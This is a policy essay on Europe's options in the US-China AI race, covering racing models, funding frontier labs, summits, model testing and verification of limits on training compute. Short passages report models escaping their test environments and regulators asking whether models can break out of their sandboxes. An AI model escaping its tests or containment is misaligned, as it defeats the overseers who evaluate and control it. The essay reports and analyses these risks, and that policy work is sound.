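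American and Chinese policy fits this description in several respects. Washington restricts chip exports to China, and Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. When some developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, American officials and some technology executives argued that slowing down could give China an advantage, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*. Both governments are also guarding their models. In October, after the American order of June, China proposed export controls on models' trained parameters, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*.

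Calling this a race between two countries leaves out the competition among American companies, which would continue even if China stopped tomorrow. China has only about a seventh of America's compute. Its developers seem to follow the leaders within months, so being first may be less profitable than politicians assume, although OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than their Chinese rivals. Andrea Correa of OMFIF, a think tank on finance and economic policy, questions the two-country framing in *Europe's AI moment* because it ignores who uses AI well and who sets the standards. Her objection is partly about a different subject, since a country can lead in using AI while laboratories elsewhere race to build it.

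*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the argument that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be safer if neither raced. The paper argues that those who want to race may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, restraint could serve each side's own interest. But governments may race even when it is unwise. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals who think second place is infinitely bad keep racing however large the potential catastrophe. A false belief that second place is ruinous could therefore start a race.

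### Speed against safety in the simplest model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the standard model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds the AI.
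3. With probability s the winner's AI works. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.

Only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. It also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

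s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and three choose 1/3, so a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the expected loss falls as teams join, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's carelessness matters.

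The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to μ = 1 and adds the cases in which teams have more information.

| Capabilities that each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real laboratories, but the direction of the effects is still informative. Less hostility always reduces the danger, while adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

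In this model, knowing rivals' progress makes things worse, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. More recent work suggests that such knowledge can help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continuously adjust their speed while facing a shared risk of disaster. They race when the risk is low, but at intermediate levels both racing and going slowly can be stable outcomes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises similar findings, including that high risk rules out racing and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results are compatible because teams in the older model choose only once and can't reward each other's restraint. Firms that respond to each other over time, as real developers do, need to see whether the other has slowed down.

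### When the third team is far behind

A European laboratory today would not fit the model's assumption that every team draws its capability from the same range. In the version with full information, the leader's safety equals the gap between the top two teams divided by e, so a third team makes the leader less careful only if it overtakes the second. Suppose the leader's capability is 1, the second team's is 0.9 and Europe's is 0.2. With e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 whether or not the European team exists. If Europe reached 0.95, the leader's safety would halve to 0.05.

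The assumption that developers are equally hostile to all rivals is also unrealistic. An American developer would presumably mind losing to a French company less than to a Chinese one, and less hostility leads to more caution.

The model leaves out resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry with fixed resources is split among more firms, more of those resources go towards speed. A European programme would compete for scarce chips and researchers, but the effect on chips would be small, because a large gigafactory's 100,000 H100-equivalents are about 0.6 per cent of today's world capacity.

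The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters more, because a laboratory in third place can still lose control of a model or let somebody steal it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind and less often when they were ahead. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of people playing a game, and companies with lawyers and regulators may behave differently. Still, it is a reason not to give a European laboratory a deadline for catching up.

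### European developers today

Mistral, founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the only European company that sells its own general-purpose models near the frontier. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. That December it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model that it said it had trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100. If the run lasted 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, it took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. Later runs may well be larger. Mistral has also bought Emmi AI, a company in Linz that makes models for industrial simulation, according to Industriemagazin's *Mistral AI*.

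Most of the others have chosen narrower products. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators, and Aleph Alpha moved away from training large general models in 2024. AMI Labs in Paris, founded by Yann LeCun, is working on world models, which simulate how the physical world behaves. Public projects are small, and OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of about €37 million. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

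The gap in model counts has not narrowed. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* reports that a blueprint published on 30 November 2026 by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, counts 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and 2 European, including the UK's. Stanford HAI's earlier count was 50, 30 and 2, so all the models added since then are American or Chinese. Snabe expects two American sites with a combined 2.4 gigawatts to have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026.

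### Building a frontier model

In April 2025 the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* said the EU was determined to become "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". *European Commission Unveils AI Adoption Strategy for Industries*, from the news aggregator Feedbagel, reports that in October the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative, which would hold competitions to build new open models and give the winners free access to EU supercomputers. Free time on JUPITER, one of those supercomputers, would be a large subsidy for a start-up, but not enough for it to reach the frontier.

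The most ambitious proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which also co-published the review by Negele and colleagues, describes a jointly governed institution with enough compute to train sovereign models and do safety research. The institution would also anchor partnerships with "bridge powers" such as the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. CFG's main premise is that if AI systems began to automate their own development, a country could not build its capabilities fast enough and would need to have them already.

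CFG expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. CERN's yearly budget is about 1.2 billion Swiss francs. At the gigafactory price of €1.40 per chip-hour, that budget would rent about 100,000 H100-equivalents all year, as many as one large gigafactory has, and leave nothing for salaries. A group of governments could therefore afford a programme of this size, but it would pay for a laboratory of roughly 2025 scale. CFG also warns against building the institution without the reforms to permits, energy and capital markets that it depends on, and those reforms are slow.

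The comparison with CERN is weaker on openness. Physicists publish nearly everything because nobody can sell or misuse a discovery like the Higgs boson, but a CERN for AI would have to keep its strongest models secret or release them to everyone, including rival laboratories and criminals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to promote secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. A publicly funded laboratory that kept its models secret would also make that debate harder.

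The effect on the race would depend on the programme's design. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A CERN for AI would do that if its members gave up their national programmes, but would add another team if they kept them. The programme's safety research seems more valuable than its models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that faster progress in safety favours restraint, although a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities. Developers elsewhere could also use the safety research even if Europe had not caught up with them.

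### Applying other people's models

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen claimed that Europe can gain the most from frontier technology without developing it. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented but others across western Europe mastered, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Soares and Jahangir call her position a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence".

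Snabe had made the same argument in private on 4 September, when he told the 27 commissioners to worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about using it to raise productivity, two Commission officials told Politico. A week earlier, a Commission expert had urged the commissioners' chiefs of staff to "reverse the logic" of the debate by identifying the most useful applications and removing obstacles to their use, rather than asking whether Europe could make leading models.

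The strategy assumes that industrial AI depends on data that American and Chinese laboratories do not have. Snabe told the Financial Times that industrial AI has lower costs, higher value and unique data, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*. A frontier laboratory can copy the public internet, but not a machine-tool maker's records of how its products fail. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* states that European companies lead the world market in industrial automation.

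European firms still make modest use of AI. The European Commission reported in October 2025 that 13.5 per cent of EU businesses used it. A year later, Snabe put the share at about one in five, with AI used mostly for drafting text, marketing and office work. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that he gives Europe 12 to 18 months to build momentum in industrial AI.

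Besides applying AI, his blueprint calls for world models, industry-specific models, and stronger European frontier models for research and cybersecurity, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). It proposes raising Europe's share of world AI compute from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. Even if world capacity slowed to doubling once a year, it would be 16 times today's by the end of 2030, and Europe would need about 48 times its present capacity to reach that share. The Commission's June proposal aims only to triple data-centre capacity. The blueprint does not bind the Commission, which will review progress in March 2027.

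The obvious objection is that Europe would be dependent on foreign models. In June an American order took two leading models away from European users, and the Chinese proposal could stop future open-weight releases, though Europeans could keep using the copies they already have. Von der Leyen seemed to accept the objection when she received the blueprint, saying that Europe had to be able to create frontier technologies and not only use them, according to Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the focus on particular sectors meant giving up on general models, she did not really answer, saying that the Commission had started with the sectors where AI would bring the greatest benefit and could widen the list.

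Critics also object to the strategy's leading advocate, Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, a seller of industrial automation. Stan (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that his appointment came weeks after Siemens helped roll back parts of the AI Act. About 40 members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, asked how the Commission would prevent privileged access, according to Dagens PS's *Kritik mot danskt AI-sändebud i EU*, and the European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry. The Commission says it checked for conflicts beforehand. Snabe suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană îl numește pe Jim Hagemann Snabe*. The economic case does not depend on Snabe's motives, since Correa makes much the same case without a stake in Siemens.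 However, Snabe's advice on which rules to simplify deserves more suspicion.

Applying foreign models adds no team to the race. It may still worsen the race slightly, because European customers' payments help American developers finance their next models. Large customers can influence safety by setting conditions in contracts, especially if they can leave. Snabe's proposed governance layer would make leaving easier by letting firms swap one model for another without rebuilding their systems. But a carmaker choosing a model will ask about price, reliability and data protection, and has little reason to ask whether the developer's test environments are secure.

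### Staying a close follower

Europe could also maintain a general-purpose model that trails the best by some months, as insurance against losing access to foreign models. This idea appears mostly as part of other plans. CFG argues that Europe needs "credible alternatives" if a few dominant companies come to control the strongest systems. Snabe told the Financial Times that Europe must be strong enough in the technology itself to have options.

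Following the frontier is much cheaper than leading it. At €1.40 per chip-hour, with chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would cost about €3 million, and one the size of Grok 4's nearly €500 million. Experiments, staff and failed runs would multiply both figures. A government could therefore support several followers for the price of one attempt to reach the frontier.

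A European model kept as insurance against losing access would need constant replacement, because a model six months behind today will be eighteen months behind next year. The insurance might also fail when Europe needed it. Followers often save money by learning from the leaders' published methods or from their models' answers, and a foreign government that cut off access would cut off the answers too. An older model would keep a tax office working but could not be relied on to find the software flaws that an attacker with a newer one could find. For cybersecurity, Europe would therefore need either a model much closer to the frontier or guaranteed access to the leading models.

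A European programme that aimed only for third place should have little effect on the race, since it would not narrow the gap between the top two. If it published its model weights, it could help other laboratories catch up with the leaders, but Chinese open-weight models already do this. It would affect safety indirectly, by giving users another substitute if regulators ordered an American model off the market.

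### Whether only builders are heard

Many supporters of a European frontier model believe that nobody will listen to Europe on safety unless it builds one. CFG argues that shaping global governance requires being able to develop frontier systems as well as evaluate them, and von der Leyen called access to the best models a question of geopolitical power.

Comparing Britain with the EU does not support this. The British government controls no frontier developer, yet its AI Security Institute already had a working relationship with the American laboratories while ENISA was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Having Mistral did not shorten the EU's wait. Britain's close intelligence ties with Washington and Google DeepMind's presence in London may explain part of the difference, so the comparison is not conclusive. Still, technical staff able to test models seem to have mattered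 more than a national developer.

Europe has also had influence for reasons other than the strength of its AI models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice because they wanted to sell in the EU, and CFG itself cites their signatures as evidence that Europe can lead. Dutch ministers got the MATCH Act softened because ASML is Dutch. China builds some of the world's best models but has had no say over American export controls, which exist in large part because of its success.

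The June order is the best evidence for the builders' side. European companies were important customers for the two models, and nobody consulted them. A European frontier model would have made the American decision matter less to them, though it would not have given them a say in it.

A more modest version of the claim is probably right. People who have trained large models can more easily judge a developer's safety tests, and few of them work in European governments. A European laboratory would give more people that experience, but it would also compete with the AI Office to employ them, and its managers would lobby for their own interests, as Mistral's have. CFG also recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry salaries. Hiring a hundred at €300,000 each would cost €30 million a year, about 6 per cent of the cost of one training run the size of Grok 4's.

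## Europe's part in international agreements and verification

Governments that control no frontier developer can still contribute to an international agreement on AI. They can host the talks, which gives them some say over the agenda. They can supply technical work that rival states trust, such as model tests, shared scientific evidence and ways to verify compliance. Or they can lead a coalition of states that bargains with both the United States and China. Europeans have done a lot of hosting and, thanks largely to Britain, some useful technical work, but the coalition is still a proposal.

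### Hosting the summits

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about cooperating on frontier AI. Silicon Republic's *Bletchley Declaration* describes this as the first notable time that the United States and China had agreed to cooperate on AI.

| Meeting | What came out of it | American and Chinese support |
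|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Warning of catastrophic risks; an international scientific report | both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies; plan for a network of national institutes | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on open and inclusive AI; investment pledges | China signed, the US and the UK did not |
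| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing the benefits of AI, with more than 80 backers | both signed |
| Dublin, October 2026 | Proposals from company leaders | a conference, not a negotiation |

The Atlantic Council's *Safety should be front and center in India's vision* argues that a host's commitment, resources and priorities determine whether a summit succeeds. They also seem to determine its subject. President Macron wanted the Paris summit to attract investment, and European governments and companies pledged about €200 billion for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. He also launched Current AI, a foundation that pays for public datasets and open-source tools. India put "impact" in its summit's title, whereas Britain had used "safety". A senior Indian official had called AI probably the last chance for developing countries to grow rich before their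 populations grow old.

The Bletchley summit had more lasting results, probably because the British government funded an institute to test models and a secretariat for the scientific report. Both continued after that government left office.

Ireland held the Dublin conference for about 1,500 people during its presidency of the EU's Council, with a slogan about competitiveness. Company leaders spoke mostly about the recent escapes of models from their tests, according to Diario Extra's *Cumbre de IA*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a flexible international body that would set standards in proportion to risk. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for compulsory "emergency brakes" on AI in critical infrastructure and a legal duty to report incidents that AI agents cause. EU law already requires some of this reporting, but only for serious harm.

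The EU's leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit on AI. Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU response to serious AI incidents, but nobody expected a major decision, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. António Costa, who chaired the meeting, said the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). China is not in the G7. It belongs to the G20 and the UN, but the United States chairs the G20 this year, and the two countries have been discussing AI without Europe.

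### Talks without Europe

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry counts a session during trade negotiations in September as the first of these talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet summarised in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

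The United States and China also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

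Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention any way to verify this. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

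Europe has no seat in the talks between the United States and China. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion column in The Brussels Times, concludes that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". Europe's absence matters more for incidents than for limits on training. The United States and China host more than 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, so they could limit most large training runs without Europe's agreement. But an incident may have European victims. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, and a US-China channel gives neither government a reason to contact the EU.

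In one of CFG's scenarios for the future of AI, a serious incident pushes governments to negotiate, and Europe's regulatory experience becomes a strategic asset. Serious incidents did occur in the summer of 2026, but the United States and China set up their channel without Europe. This was only a partial test of the scenario, because the two countries had agreed to talk before the incidents, and a disaster with many deaths might bring in more governments.

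Every European state has a vote at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and chose Geneva for the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, so Europeans who favour the UN will often be closer to Beijing than to Washington on procedure.

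China is also building institutions that it leads. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China had proposed a year earlier, followed on 29 July. European governments have little to offer these countries that competes with cheap Chinese models, except perhaps help testing those models.

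### Testing models and sharing evidence

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons, and tries to break their safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free, so other governments can repeat its methods.

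The Institute has no legal right to test AI models. A developer can refuse, limit what testers see, or release a model regardless of what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI did agree in late 2024 to let the Institute and its American counterpart jointly test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American government can also restrict access. Its order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and, on its face, covered British government testers.

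| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | agreements with developers | legal powers, backed by fines |
| Usual time of testing | often before release | so far mostly documents, not tests |
| Staff for frontier safety | more than 100 technical staff | 38 in the AI safety team, July 2026 |
| Can stop a release | no | can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
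| National security work | yes | no mandate |

The AI Office has so far relied on asking developers questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office's first security requests included a question about whether developers' models run in environments that they cannot break out of. A tester with access could check this by trying to break out.

The Institute and the Office could help each other. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and does not obviously exclude British ones. But developers share unreleased models with the Institute partly because it cannot punish them. If its staff also worked for a regulator that can impose fines, developers might share less with the Institute. It would be safer for the Institute to share its methods and train the Office's staff, while the Office collects its own evidence.

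Some of this sharing already happens. The EU, France and the UK belong to a ten-member international network with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya. Members have tested the same models in parallel to find out why their results differ. An agreement that depended on test results would need this kind of testing, because otherwise each side could choose the laboratory whose results it preferred. China is not a member, so the network cannot yet settle a dispute between the two leading AI powers.

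The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has wider participation. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the UK hosts its secretariat, and according to Negele and colleagues, 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate its experts. It summarises research on what models can do, which risks are supported by evidence and how well safeguards work, without recommending policies. China took part, but the American government did not back the second edition in February 2026. The report gives negotiators a common set of facts, but it relies on published research and cannot include findings that companies keep private.

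The AI Office may come to hold incident data that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily collect alone. The AI Act requires American and Chinese developers that offer systemic-risk models in the EU to send the Office the same reports of serious incidents, and few other authorities can ask this of both. If Chinese developers complied, the Office could compare failures across the two industries and publish the patterns without naming companies. Europe could then bring these findings to an incident channel.

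### What checking a limit on training would take

If governments agreed to ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, inspectors would have to find out where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. At 40 per cent of full speed, a run at that limit would take about 29 million H100-days, or 289 days on 100,000 H100s.

Under a declaration system, each country would list its large data centres, with their chips and power supply. Undeclared sites are a harder problem, but satellites, grid records and heat can reveal a site with 100,000 H100s, which draw about 140 megawatts. A country could try to hide a training run by dividing it among ten 14-megawatt sites that look like ordinary data centres, although the slower links between them would lengthen the training. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when they found that Iraq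 had hidden a weapons programme at undeclared sites. They later gained wider rights of access.

**Chip accounting.** Inspectors would compare makers' sales records with the chips on site. A random sample is enough for a single site. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would reveal the loss about 95 per cent of the time, since the chance of finding all 300 in place is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. But a 1 per cent loss worldwide would be 171,000 of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete the forbidden run in under six months if somebody gathered them in one place.

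The accounts are far less accurate than that today. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The difference, about 1.3 million chips, could in principle finish the run in about three weeks. An agreement would therefore probably have to start with new chips, which manufacturers can register as they leave the factory, and wait for the untracked ones to age.

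Counting chips does not show whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers keep a record of each training run, including copies of the model saved at intervals, and that inspectors repeat parts of the run. If a developer had invented a tenth of the record, repeating 30 of 1,000 segments, chosen at random, would miss the fraud about 4 per cent of the time. Repeating them would take 3 per cent of the original compute, or about five weeks on JUPITER for a run at the limit.

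Newer training methods make limits on training compute harder to verify. A developer may have a model attempt millions of problems and train it on the successful attempts. Much of that computation looks like serving customers, so a developer could disguise part of the training run. Such limits would also miss gains from better algorithms, as the AI Act's threshold does.

Inspections would expose trade secrets, customers' data and sometimes military work. CFG suggests that Europe could act as an international broker and help limit this exposure by offering hardware tracking, secure computation and tamper-evident logs. Secure computation would let inspectors check a calculation without seeing the model or the data behind it, but for the largest models this is still mostly a research problem.

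| Part of the system | What Europeans could supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Practice from EU rules under which data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report their energy use | Authority over the sites abroad that hold about 95% of compute |
| Chip accounting | Records of where ASML's machines are | Sales records of American and Chinese chip firms |
| Inspectors | The EU's nuclear inspectors, who check civil material even in France | Staff who understand training runs |
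| Repeating parts of a run | British testers, JUPITER | Developers' permission, and a secure separate machine |
| Sealed logging devices | Security chips from Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics | Access to the designs of AI processors |

A broker also has to be acceptable to both sides. The Netherlands has withheld chip-making machines from China at Washington's request, and most EU states are American allies through NATO. Washington, for its part, regards EU digital rules as hostile to American companies. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept the Commission's word that the other had kept its promise.

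The United States and China might accept European equipment more easily, because their engineers could take a device apart and test it before trusting it. A separate agency could employ inspectors of many nationalities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does from Vienna. Switzerland, which is in neither the EU nor NATO and plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, would be a more plausible home for it than Brussels. Europe could start building and testing such devices now without a treaty, and negotiators are more likely to agree to checks that already work.

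### A coalition of other states

CFG recommends that Europe form a partnership with the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which it calls AI bridge powers, to combine strengths outside the US-China rivalry. Its case depends on the partners sharing interests, having enough combined weight to matter and being able to act together.

The members share an interest in access. The American order of June cut off Japanese and Indian users as well as Europeans, and none of these countries wants to depend on the goodwill of the United States or China. They agree less about safety. India used its summit to press for wider access to AI and the infrastructure behind it. South Korea has copied parts of the AI Act but set very small fines, and Japan regulates lightly. A coalition would be easier to hold together if it demanded reliable access to models rather than limits on them.

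The EU and the five bridge powers have considerable combined weight on paper. By the IMF's estimates for 2025, they produce about a third of the world's output, more than the United States. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, Japanese companies dominate several chipmaking chemicals and tools, and ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These countries could slow the growth of compute everywhere, but only by stopping sales that their own companies depend on. A European embargo on chipmaking machines is hard to believe for the same reason. Taiwan, which makes the chips, is not on CFG's list of bridge powers and could hardly join against Washington's wishes.

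The coalition's ability to act together is the weakest part of the case. The EU decides foreign policy by unanimity, so one government can block a common position. Trade policy needs only a qualified majority of governments, which suggests that an AI coalition would work better through trade rules and market access than through joint diplomacy. But the 27 governments also disagree about money. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* attributes the slow start of the gigafactories to a dispute over competitiveness spending in the 2028-2034 budget.

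Europe's dependence on American protection is a bigger obstacle while Russia wages war on the continent. Ukraine became the second main subject of the Dublin summit in November, a day after American envoys flew there to meet President Zelensky. Leaders who need Washington's help in peace talks are unlikely to threaten it over AI in the same week. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops.

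Supporters can reply that a coalition could cooperate without confronting anyone. Five governments and the EU could recognise each other's tests, exchange incident reports and ask for the same terms when they buy AI for public services. American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to accept a single set of terms that covered a third of the world economy. CFG also wants the Code of Practice to become a global baseline, and the partners could adopt it in their purchasing without passing new laws. This kind of cooperation looks achievable, though it would do little to restrain a developer that thought it was close to a decisive lead.

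### The calls to slow down and European law

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate their pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic immediately agreed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed the call, while Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang resisted it, according to a column in The Brussels Times. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned shortly before the essay appeared, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported.

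The column points out that American developers would put themselves at a disadvantage by slowing down alone, but would preserve their lead if China had to slow down too. Amodei paired his proposal with tighter export controls and action against distillation, to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. The American companies' commercial motives make it harder for Beijing to accept a pace they have proposed, even though the safety concern may be valid. Trump also rejected a slowdown. Before the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

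No European law limits how fast a developer may advance or how much compute it may use. The AI Act's safety duties and the Code of Practice can delay a release. The Commission can also take a dangerous model off the EU market, but the developer could go on training its successor elsewhere.

If OpenAI or Anthropic offered to accept embedded evaluators as a commitment in dealing with the Commission over the summer's incidents, the Commission could make that commitment binding under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Both companies have already said they want such evaluators, so they would give up little by committing, and they could no longer quietly drop the commitment when competition grew fiercer. The decision would bind only the companies that offered the commitment, so Meta and the Chinese developers could still refuse.

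An agreement between developers to slow down might be illegal in Europe. The EU's founding treaty forbids companies from agreeing to limit production or technical development, and the Commission can fine violators up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Agreements can be exempt if their benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm to competition, but developers would have to show that slowing down was necessary for safety and not a way to protect their lead. An agreement on common safety tests would be much easier to defend than one on release dates or the size of training runs. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on which forms of cooperation it would accept.

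The EU could also pass a law banning models trained above a set amount of compute from its market. The ban would bind American and Chinese developers equally, at least on paper, and nobody could accuse it of preserving an American lead. But a developer that cared more about staying at the frontier than about Europe, roughly a fifth of its market, would sell Europeans an older model and keep training larger ones. To slow frontier development, governments would need a limit that also applied where the chips are, mostly in the United States and China, and a way to verify compliance.
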